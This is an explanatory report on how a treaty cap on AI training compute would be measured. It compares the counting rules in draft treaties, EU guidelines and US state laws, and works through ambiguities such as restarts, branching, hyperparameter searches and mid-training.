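# How a treaty limit on AI training compute would be counted

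## What is training compute, and why would a treaty need rules for counting it?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence model. Researchers usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Totals are written in scientific notation, so 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. Some laws already use such totals to pick out models for scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains that the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

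Several research and campaign groups want to go further and have drafted treaties that would forbid training above a fixed total amount of compute, which this report calls a compute cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP.

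No such treaty is in force, and none looks close. Scher and colleagues themselves write that the political will does not yet exist. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump rejected an AI industry executive's proposal to slow the development of the most advanced models. The executive conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may be out of reach, according to Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026).

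### Where the operations come from

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts the text that comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model multiplies those numbers by its parameters (also called weights) and adds up the results, layer after layer. The parameters start out more or less random, and training is the process of finding better values for them.

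Each training step has two parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. The training software compares these predictions with the actual tokens and computes an error. In the backward pass, the software works through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the error. It then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Running a finished model to answer a user's question is called inference and uses only forward passes.

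FLOP, the total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would be the car's speed. In MIRI's example, 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would take 730 days to perform 10^24 operations, which works out at about 10^15 operations per second for each chip. At the same speed, 1,600 H100s would take about a week and use the same training compute.

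### Six operations per parameter per token

A developer can estimate training compute without looking at any chip. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so the pass costs about 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much because each layer needs two calculations of that size. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters. The other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the software needs before it can deal with the layer below. That makes 4 operations, and 6 in all. With P for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, training compute C is

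C ≈ (2 + 4) · P · D = 6 · P · D

The formula goes back to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and regulators have since taken it up.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published enough about its V3 model to work the sum. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model: for each token, a routing step selects a few blocks of parameters and leaves the others idle. Only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. Pretraining, the first and most general stage, covered 14.8 trillion tokens. So

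C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a little over three times MIRI's proposed cap. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high. That mistake is plausible because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the most detailed official counting rule, define P as the total number of parameters. However, they restrict the formula to "some dense" models. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, and V3 does not.

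The formula also misses part of the computation, because it counts only operations that involve parameters. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token draws on the tokens before it through a mechanism called attention, and part of that work involves no parameters. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model from Meta, puts the missing part at 6 · S · d · L operations per token, where S is the length of the text sequence in tokens, d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it) and L is the number of layers.

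Kaplan and colleagues dropped the attention term because it is small when the model's width is far greater than a twelfth of the sequence length. In a standard transformer 8,000 numbers wide, attention adds about 4 per cent to the rest of the compute when sequences are 4,000 tokens long. With sequences of 128,000 tokens, it would take a third more compute than everything else combined. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines gives this condition but, apparently by mistake, compares a twelfth of the sequence length with the number of parameters instead of the width. Read literally, the footnote allows the term to be dropped for any model with billions of parameters, however long its sequences.

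### The stages of a model's development

Pretraining is only the first stage of a model's development. DeepSeek's report on V3 breaks down the model's training in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek then did continued training, in which a developer resumes the same procedure on more specific material. This stage took 119,000 GPU-hours and let V3 handle longer texts, first up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000.

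Everything after that is post-training, for which DeepSeek reports 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2 per cent of the total. It had two parts, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same forward and backward passes as pretraining, on a much smaller set of examples that demonstrate the kind of answer the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Generating a rollout takes only forward passes, and a developer may generate a great many rollouts for each adjustment. The grader can be a second model that was itself trained.

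Published totals rarely include two further kinds of work. The first is synthetic data generation, in which one model writes training material for another. V3's post-training used outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. This is called distillation, with R1 as the teacher, and DeepSeek's breakdown has no line for training R1. The second is experiments, such as small trial runs, abandoned designs, and tests that change one component to see what it contributes. DeepSeek states that its figures exclude earlier research and experiments of this kind.

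V3 dates from December 2024, and its proportions are a poor guide to newer models. A year before the latest models appeared, Erben and colleagues already wrote that it was becoming less accurate to describe training as one dominant pretraining phase. Developers were generating more of their training data with other models and using self-play, a method from game-playing AI in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts. Both methods rely heavily on forward passes. Developers were also updating their models so often that it was hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) describes training at the AI company Anthropic as two stages, one of which, reinforcement learning, teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. A count that covered only pretraining would miss the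 stage that teaches models much of what people use them for.

### Why drafters cap compute and not capability

Limiting the arithmetic used in training is an indirect way to prevent dangerous capabilities. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that the threshold would ideally be on capabilities themselves. But nobody can know what a model is capable of until it has been trained, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. Training compute can be estimated before pretraining starts, because the developer has already chosen the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D), and the formula 6PD gives the approximate total.

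Compute is also hard to hide, unlike a better training algorithm. Training near the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain, cost a great deal and draw a lot of power. DeepSeek ran 2,048 chips for nearly two months to pretrain V3. Scher and colleagues base their verification scheme on these traces, using supply-chain tracking, power monitoring and inspections.

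Compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Within one family of models, prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, with data and parameters growing in step. Specific abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early models in the development of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

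The relation between training compute and capability changes over time, because better algorithms and data get more out of each operation. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and adds that the recent trend looks much faster. At the threefold rate, a model trained at the cap two years from now would be as capable as one trained today with about nine times the compute.

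Recent evidence weakens the case for caps. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss strong models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic proposes lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP and giving more attention to what models can do. MIRI's draft combines its cap with a ban on certain research into algorithms and lets the parties change the number later. Both approaches still rely on counting compute, but include measures to address the problem that a fixed number becomes outdated.

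A compute threshold can trigger reporting requirements or prohibit training above it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute as a filter to identify models that need a closer look. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to file some reports. Under a treaty cap, the count determines whether a state has violated the treaty, so an ambiguity that a regulator could settle with a phone call might lead one rival state to accuse another of a violation.

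### What a bare number leaves open

Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Even if both mean to comply, they still have to decide which operations to count, and there is no agreed standard. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that published estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pretraining run. The AI Act uses a broader, cumulative count that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

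The European Commission has had to write many detailed rules about what counts as training compute. If a developer generates 100 samples of non-public training data and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for failed experiments does not count if they produced only lessons for the researchers. Compute used for safety evaluations or to train a teacher model for distillation does not count either.

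The choice of what to count can decide whether a state is in breach. Suppose one of the two states uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain a model and another 2 × 10^23 to generate candidate training texts, nine in ten of which it discards. The usual research convention counts only the pretraining, so the total is 9 × 10^23, which is under the cap. Including the compute for the texts it kept raises the total to 9.2 × 10^23, still under the cap. The Commission's rule also includes the compute for the discarded texts, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^24 and puts the state in breach.

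The same problem arose within a day of Anthropic's disclosure. A forum user, backslashN (2026), relayed the company's figure in *backslashN's Shortform* and added that, according to a separate clarification on social media, it included post-training. As relayed, the clarification does not cover synthetic data or discarded experiments. The disclosure was voluntary, and no legal consequences depended on it.

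The unit also needs a definition. Chips can work with numbers of different precision, meaning the number of bits used for each, and lower precision is faster. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers (FP8), where older practice used 32 bits (FP32). The Commission counts every operation as one, whatever the precision. A state could argue in good faith that an 8-bit operation should count as a quarter of a 32-bit one. If all of V3's pretraining had been in FP8, that reading would cut the model's count from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 8 × 10^23, taking it from three times the cap to below it. Chips can also calculate with whole numbers, which are not floating-point numbers, so a treaty that mentioned only FLOP, read literally, would not cover a model trained that way.

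A treaty also has to specify whether its cap applies to each training run or to the model as a whole. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, and a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, then trains it further a month later with another 6 × 10^23. Both runs are lawful if the cap applies to each run, but if it applies to the model, the second run breaks the treaty two-thirds of the way through. Developers can also merge two trained models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. The Commission counts the compute used to train both original models toward the merged model's total. A cap on training runs might count none of it toward the merged model, because the merged model was not itself produced by a training run.

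## Which texts propose a counting rule, and what does each one limit?

A counting rule specifies which operations count, in what unit, and which run or model they are assigned to. Drafters disagree about whether a cap should apply to a run or to a model, and some leave the question open. Some have written a detailed counting rule without choosing a number for the cap, while others have chosen a number but written almost no rule.

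Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries are calling for an international body to monitor AI safety. This would be a more modest step than a compute cap. The EU supports the proposal, but the United States resists it.

### Miotti's 2023 treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. States would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above it, civilian or military. Anyone developing or using a system between this threshold and a lower Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safety regulations, for example on information security and outside audits.

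Because the limit applies to systems, it would also cover existing models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is over the limit, and anyone can download its parameters. A state that ratified Miotti's treaty would have to outlaw every copy.

The treaty contains little guidance on how to count compute. Both thresholds refer to "the compute required to develop" AI systems, but Miotti defines neither development nor a training run. The definition of compute includes the resources used to train, validate, deploy and run AI, so one state could count only the final training run while another added all the testing. "Required" is also ambiguous. If a developer wastes half of its 1.6 × 10^24 operations on a badly chosen setting, the system arguably required only 8 × 10^23. The unit is clearer, since FLOP means 32-bit operations. In a forum post also called *An international treaty to implement a global compute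 cap*, Miotti's co-drafter introduced the text and invited follow-up work to describe the compute limits in more detail.

### The two drafts from MIRI's circle

Two closely related drafts apply the limit to the training run. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft describes its authors as neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and it is offered as an illustration.

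*Article IV* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. States would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. *Article II* defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training has its usual meaning but also covers any further training of a model that existed before the treaty came into force.

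Scher and colleagues published MIRI's own agreement on 18 November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The agreement sets the same three thresholds as the book's draft and defines FLOP, training run, pretraining and post-training in almost identical words. MIRI's later, shorter *Summary* repeats the thresholds.

The two drafts differ more over permission. Under the book's draft, a run is considered approved if an international agency does not respond to a report within 30 days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer. Under the November agreement, inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the training site and approve the run in writing. Runs above 10^22 FLOP are also limited to techniques on an approved list.

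Scher and colleagues give a separate reason for each number. They set the main cap slightly below the training compute of strong models from mid-2025, at a scale where they do not expect danger from current algorithms. The lower cap on post-training covers existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were public. A treaty cannot realistically stop people from using those models, but it can forbid large modifications to them. Reaching the 10^22 FLOP threshold would take 16 H100 chips about a week, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. The agreement's technical body could also authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

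A state that went on using DeepSeek-V3 would thus comply with MIRI's agreement and violate Miotti's, although both have a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

Specialists do not always distinguish training runs from models. Scher and colleagues illustrate their thresholds with a chart of finished models, each plotted at its training compute. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when states should relax such a cap. Finke assumes a method similar to MIRI's but describes it as an upper limit on the computational power used to train "an AI", which is most naturally a limit per model. By contrast, *The Closing Window* (2026), a plan for restraining AI development based on the same agreement, applies the prohibition to training runs. If researchers who know the text paraphrase it in both ways, two governments could sign it with different limits in mind.

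Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the enforcement measures in eight proposals but take no position on how high the cap should be. They find that hidden chips become much harder to detect as the threshold falls, because smaller facilities look like ordinary buildings. This is a practical argument against a very low cap under any counting rule.

### Counting everything that led to a model

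David A. Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, proposed a much broader count in 2023. The Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page lists the proposal as a set of rules against a "lab leak" accident during training. The limit applies to running a compute graph, a planned computation with all its steps and inputs. Above a "Frontier" threshold, inspectors would have to oversee the computation while it runs. Above a higher "Horizon" threshold, the rules would forbid it by default.

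Dalrymple gives no number for either threshold but describes the counting rule in detail. The rule includes all computation in the causal history of the planned run, back to before September 2021. This covers the compute behind any existing model the run starts from, any model that generated some of the training data, and any model that contributed to those. Dalrymple measures the total in "standard FLOPs", a unit that weights operations by their precision.

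Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, uses a similar definition in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* and gives the technical details in its *Appendixes*. Aguirre starts from a model's output and traces back to every digital computation that could have changed it by producing a different result. Those computations form the "compute causal graph". Training compute is everything in that graph for a given model, including data preparation and fine-tuning. The tracing continues through earlier models and stops where a human has significantly changed the material. The total for a model distilled from a teacher therefore includes the teacher's training compute. If a developer trains several trial models and a human decides which to discard, the discarded ones do not count.

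Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s for running it after training. At that speed, performing 10^27 operations would take about four months.

Keep the Future Human has no treaty articles, but Aguirre gives an example of how states could reach a treaty. The US government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed the cap. It would then require them to register runs above an estimated 10^25 FLOP. Later, the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would negotiate an agreement and set up an international agency.

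Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, but the two count compute differently. For a single model trained on human-written data, Aguirre's count is the total that developers customarily report, so the full thousandfold difference applies. The difference is smaller for a model that depends on several earlier ones, because Aguirre adds their compute to the new model's total, while MIRI's limit covers each run separately.

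### Drafts that leave the count to others

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty without specifying a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and decide how to calculate it. Developers could exceed it if they accepted audits of their models, security and management. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, states would have to ensure that its developer paused work on it.

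Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to count only pretraining or to include post-training and even running the finished model. They call finding the best method a research priority. Leaving the choice of method to the institutes has an advantage, since a treaty is slow to amend and training methods change quickly. But states would have to ratify the treaty before they knew how strict it was. The institutes would also have to agree on a method, and when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, only several bodies that did similar work.

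The same review describes the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), which Tolga Bilge proposed in 2023. Under TAISC, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop one above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Trager and colleagues suggested regulation from 10^24 FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI combined a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with the number of parameters and the model's expected capabilities.

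Lists of treaty thresholds can mislead. Scholefield and colleagues, for example, give the threshold in Miotti's treaty as 10^21 FLOP, but that is where regulation would begin. The ban would begin at 10^24 FLOP.

### Official rules and accounting advice

The European Commission's guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, interpret the AI Act, whose threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to individual models. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the indicative test for whether the rules for general-purpose AI cover a model at all is 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to generate language, images or audio.

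The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, such a company takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure and the model is in the AI Act's highest-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

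Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by inspecting models, restricting access to them and imposing fines. A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The EU's 10^25 compute threshold may change. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing how people run AI models, still gave 10^25 as the figure in force.

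In the United States, President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the government has since revoked it. California used the same threshold in SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The threshold applies to each model, and the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It includes both integer and floating-point operations.

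New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published advice on measuring training compute. The advice sets no legal limit.

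In February 2025, Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier proposed seven principles for writing standards on AI cost and compute accounting, but no cap. Their principles cover the whole development project, while most drafters count compute for a single run or model. The principles aim to give developers fewer ways to game the count, avoid discouraging work that reduces risk, and let different companies and countries apply the standard consistently. The first two aims can conflict, because exempting safety work gives developers a reason to label other work as safety, while counting it can push a model over the threshold.

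### Four kinds of counting rule

The texts fall into four groups according to which compute they count. A per-run count treats each training run separately. A cumulative count adds up the compute used across the stages of one model's development. A causal-history count also adds, recursively, the compute used to develop every earlier model that contributed. A project count covers the developer's whole effort and can include work that contributed nothing to the finished model.

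Suppose a developer trains a large model and then trains a smaller one on its outputs. The developer also fine-tunes the smaller model and abandons a third design. A per-run count totals each training run separately. A cumulative count adds the smaller model's pretraining to its fine-tuning. A causal-history count also adds the large model's training, and a project count may add the compute used on the abandoned design.

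| What the rule charges | Text | Highest threshold (FLOP) | Effect above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run | If Anyone Builds It | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | Prohibited |
| A run | Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | Prohibited |
| A model | European Commission | 10^25 | Extra duties |
| A model | SB 53 | 10^26 | Extra duties |
| A model, with no method of counting | Miotti | 10^24 | Prohibited, including possession and use |
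| A model's causal history | Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | Prohibited |
| A planned run's causal history | Dalrymple | No number | Prohibited by default |
| A whole project | Casper and colleagues | No number | Depends on the law that uses the standard |
| Left to safety institutes | Scholefield and colleagues | No number | Audits and a possible pause |

The choice of counting rule matters most when developers build on existing models. *Beyond Training* cites four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities while staying below a training-compute threshold. In three of them, a developer reuses earlier training by fine-tuning a smaller trained model, taking components from existing models, or expanding a trained model into a larger one. A per-run count includes only the new training. MIRI's lower cap on post-training only partly solves this problem,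 because a developer can still add up to 10^23 FLOP in a run. A causal-history count includes the earlier training too. With a cumulative count, the result depends on which earlier models the drafters treat as part of the new one.

The remaining technique is to use more compute each time the finished model answers a question. No count of training compute can cover this, and *Beyond Training* finds that neither the AI Act's threshold nor Biden's order put any obligation on it. Aguirre tries to restrict it with a separate limit on running speed.

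Broader counts also require more records. An inspector can find most of the evidence for a per-run count where the training takes place, but a causal-history count also requires figures for models that other companies trained, perhaps years earlier and in countries outside the treaty.

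## Where does one training run end and the next begin?

A per-run count works only if both states can tell one run from the next. Scher and colleagues, like the If Anyone Builds It treaty, define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Their examples include the usual stages of training and large hyperparameter searches. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step.

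Pretraining is the run that first optimises a model's parameters on large datasets, so that the model learns general patterns "prior to any task- or domain-specific adaptation". Any later run counts as post-training, and so does all further training of older models. Post-training has a cap of 10^23 FLOP, which is lower than the main cap of 10^24.

These definitions separate training from other uses of a chip fairly well. Answering users' questions does not change a model's parameters, so it is not training. But the definitions give no method for counting runs. "Process" could mean one launch of a program, one stage of development, or everything a developer does to a model from its first random parameters to its release. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities and that the thresholds need a more precise definition.

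Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over vaguer language. They cite as a precedent the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But the negotiators also had to define what the limit applied to. A companion treaty of 1976 covered peaceful explosions and allowed 150 kilotons for a single explosion and 1,500 for a group, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*. It defined a group as explosions at most five seconds apart, at sites that can be linked in a chain with no link longer than 40 kilometres. A protocol to the 1974 treaty adds up the yields of all explosions within a tenth of a second of each other and inside a circle two kilometres across. Neither compute draft has a comparable rule for grouping runs.

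### Restarts and abandoned branches

Large training runs rarely finish without interruption. Chips fail, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters and whatever else it needs to continue. After a crash, training resumes from the latest checkpoint.

Suppose a developer has used 6×10^23 FLOP to pretrain a model when the system crashes, and uses another 2×10^23 after the restart. If this is all one run, it totals 8×10^23 FLOP and is lawful. If the restart begins a new run, that run counts as post-training because it follows the pretraining run, and it uses twice the lower cap, which applies to post-training. The developer could argue that both parts are pretraining, since no adaptation has happened yet. But the definition refers to "the training run" that first optimises the parameters, which suggests that only one run can count as pretraining.

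Other parts of the text suggest that an interrupted run still counts as the same run when it resumes. Under Article IV, a state that discovers a run above the thresholds must halt it, and the run "may only resume with approval". The agreement's technical body can also pause a run until it considers continuing safe. If a run can resume after an official halt, it can presumably also resume after an accidental interruption, such as a power cut.

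Longer breaks are harder to classify. A developer might shelve a half-trained model for eight months, then continue with new data and a revised training program. Under Article IV, before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the state must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the technical body approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run. This suggests that a run is whatever the state declared, and that it lasts as long as the work stays within the plan. But the draft doesn't define a run this way, and a state could reasonably argue that resuming with new data after eight months is a large change to the same run.

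When a developer branches a training run, the branches could be counted separately or together. A developer who wants to compare two recipes can copy a checkpoint, train each copy differently and keep the better one. If the shared part took 6×10^23 FLOP and each branch took 3×10^23, the model that the developer keeps took 9×10^23 FLOP to train, but the chips performed 1.2×10^24 in total. The definition of a training run refers to "an AI's parameters", and after the split there are two sets of parameters, which favours treating each branch as its own run. However, a single program may have managed both branches as one experiment, and the draft's definition of FLOP refers to operations "done", which would include those in the discarded branch. Both points favour counting the branches together.

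Accidental branches are common too. If the error shoots up, the developer may go back to an earlier checkpoint, change a setting and try again. Repeating 3 per cent of a run planned at 9.8×10^23 FLOP brings the operations performed to about 1.01×10^24. If the discarded steps count, a state that planned to stay under the cap has broken it because of a technical fault.

A developer may also keep both branches and release them as two models. For closely related models like these, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest that policymakers may want to regulate the developer or the whole family of models instead of each model, but they do not work out how.

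### One search or a hundred runs

Before a large run, developers often train smaller models with different hyperparameters to see which work best. Suppose a developer tries 100 settings and spends 5×10^22 FLOP on each. The search uses 5×10^24 FLOP in total, which is five times the cap if it counts as one training run. If each setting counts as a separate run, each uses a twentieth of the cap but would still need a report and approval, because it is above 10^22 FLOP.

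The wording favours counting a whole hyperparameter search as one run, because the list of training runs includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" rather than the individual trials within them. On this reading, the developer could test 20 settings, but a twenty-first would break the cap.

The cap is meant to prevent dangerous models, which suggests counting each run in a search separately, because a hundred models trained with 5×10^22 FLOP each are all weak. The drafters may have listed searches only to make clear that a trial run is still training. Searches can help developers find better training methods, but the agreement covers that in its separate restrictions on research.

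Both readings leave some cases open. The draft does not define "large-scale", so it is unclear whether trying five settings counts as a search. It is also unclear how to count the runs when a developer trains ten models, studies the results for a week and then chooses the next ten. In some automated searches, the software copies parameters from the best trials into the others partway through. The trials then share their training, so it is hard to argue that they are a hundred separate runs.

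### A model with no final version

Some training has no planned end. Suppose a developer updates a model every week on recent text, using 2×10^22 FLOP each time. If every update counts as a separate post-training run, each reaches only a fifth of the lower cap, and the developer can continue indefinitely, even though a year of updates adds up to 1.04×10^24 FLOP, more than the main cap. If the updates count as one continuous run, the developer exceeds the lower cap in the sixth week.

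A continuous run also conflicts with the reporting rule, which requires a state to estimate the total FLOP before the run starts. Because a run with no end has no total, the state would have to choose a date or an amount of compute at which to stop and report again. The state would then in effect be deciding where each run ends.

The European Commission avoids this problem by counting per model. It acknowledges in its guidelines that techniques such as merging make it difficult to say where a model begins and ends, so it defines a model broadly. A model's life begins at the start of the "large pre-training run", the main run that builds its general abilities. Everything the same developer does to the model afterwards, even after release, counts as part of that model. The developer estimates the total compute before the main run, then monitors the actual figure throughout the model's life.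 Restarts and weekly updates therefore all count towards one total.

The Commission instead asks when a new model begins. Small experimental runs before the main one don't count as part of the model's life, but the guidelines give no figure for how "large" the main run must be. Two officials might disagree about whether a trial at a tenth of full scale was an experiment or the beginning of the model, particularly if the developer went on to use the trial's parameters. If the developer did reuse them, a separate provision would add the trial's compute to the total.

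### Where pretraining stops

Under the MIRI draft, the same training can be lawful or prohibited depending on whether part of it is classed as pretraining or post-training. Suppose a developer trains a new model with 4×10^23 FLOP on general web text, then continues with 5×10^23 FLOP on text rich in mathematics and computer code. If all of this is pretraining, the total is 9×10^23 FLOP and the state complies. If the second part is post-training, it is five times the lower cap that applies to post-training. If the developer had mixed the same texts evenly from the beginning, there would be no second stage to classify.

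The answer depends on when "task- or domain-specific adaptation" begins. That point is harder to identify now that many developers add a stage, called mid-training, between broad initial training and fine-tuning on a small set of examples. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls mid-training an essential part of the modern process and describes the compute it uses as between the amounts used for pretraining and post-training.

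Researchers have not agreed on what mid-training is. *OctoThinker* (2025) offers its own definition because there is no accepted one, and says the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) also finds no standard definition. It describes a phase that combines general pretraining data with more specialised material, often including code, mathematics and examples of instructions, and says there may be several such phases.

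A state that wanted to classify mid-training as post-training could point out that mathematics and code are domains. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stage as systematically improving specified abilities, such as mathematics and coding. The draft also says "any" adaptation, so even a modest shift towards code might count as the end of pretraining.

The opposite case is about as strong. General data stays in the mix, and Tu and colleagues say the stage maintains the model's basic abilities. *OctoThinker* lists preparation for post-training among its aims, which implies that post-training has not started. Ordinary pretraining data also contains plenty of code and mathematics. If the share of code rises gradually from 20 to 60 per cent, there is no obvious point at which learning general patterns becomes adaptation to a domain.

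Some mid-training has little to do with subject matter. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counts changing the training schedule and extending the length of text a model can handle as mid-training. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists its length extension separately from pretraining. If the chips worked at the same rate in both stages, the extension took about 1.5×10^23 FLOP, which is above MIRI's lower cap. Handling longer texts is neither a task nor a domain, so the extension could still count as pretraining under the draft's wording.

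The training method does not determine where one run ends and the next begins either. Kaplan separates pretraining from a second stage of reinforcement learning, and a treaty could count these as separate runs. But under the MIRI draft, pretraining can include reinforcement learning if it happens before adaptation. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) proposes a method for using reinforcement learning in the intermediate stage, so treaty drafters can no longer assume that pretraining and reinforcement learning come in a fixed order.

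The draft also leaves a gap for specialised models. If a developer trains a model from scratch only on medical records, the training is specific to a domain from the first step, so the model arguably has no pretraining as the draft defines it. In that case, no later training comes "after" pretraining, and the lower cap never applies.

The draft is clearer about older models, because it counts all their further training as post-training. But a model might be only partly trained on the day the agreement takes effect. If the developer has used 3×10^23 FLOP and plans to use another 6×10^23, the state has to decide whether the model has already been "created". If it has, the rest of the planned training is prohibited.

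### Each run or the total

Article IV applies the lower cap to "any post-training run", and neither MIRI's draft nor If Anyone Builds It limits the total compute used across successive runs. Ten post-training runs of 9×10^22 FLOP each would therefore comply, although together they use 9×10^23 FLOP.

Other passages by the same drafters suggest different limits. The main body of MIRI's report describes a restriction on "total training FLOP", and a note on the definitions refers to the total operations used to train an AI. The 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues keeps the phrase about total FLOP but leaves the treaty articles to an online appendix. Someone who read only that version could easily think the cap limits each model's total.

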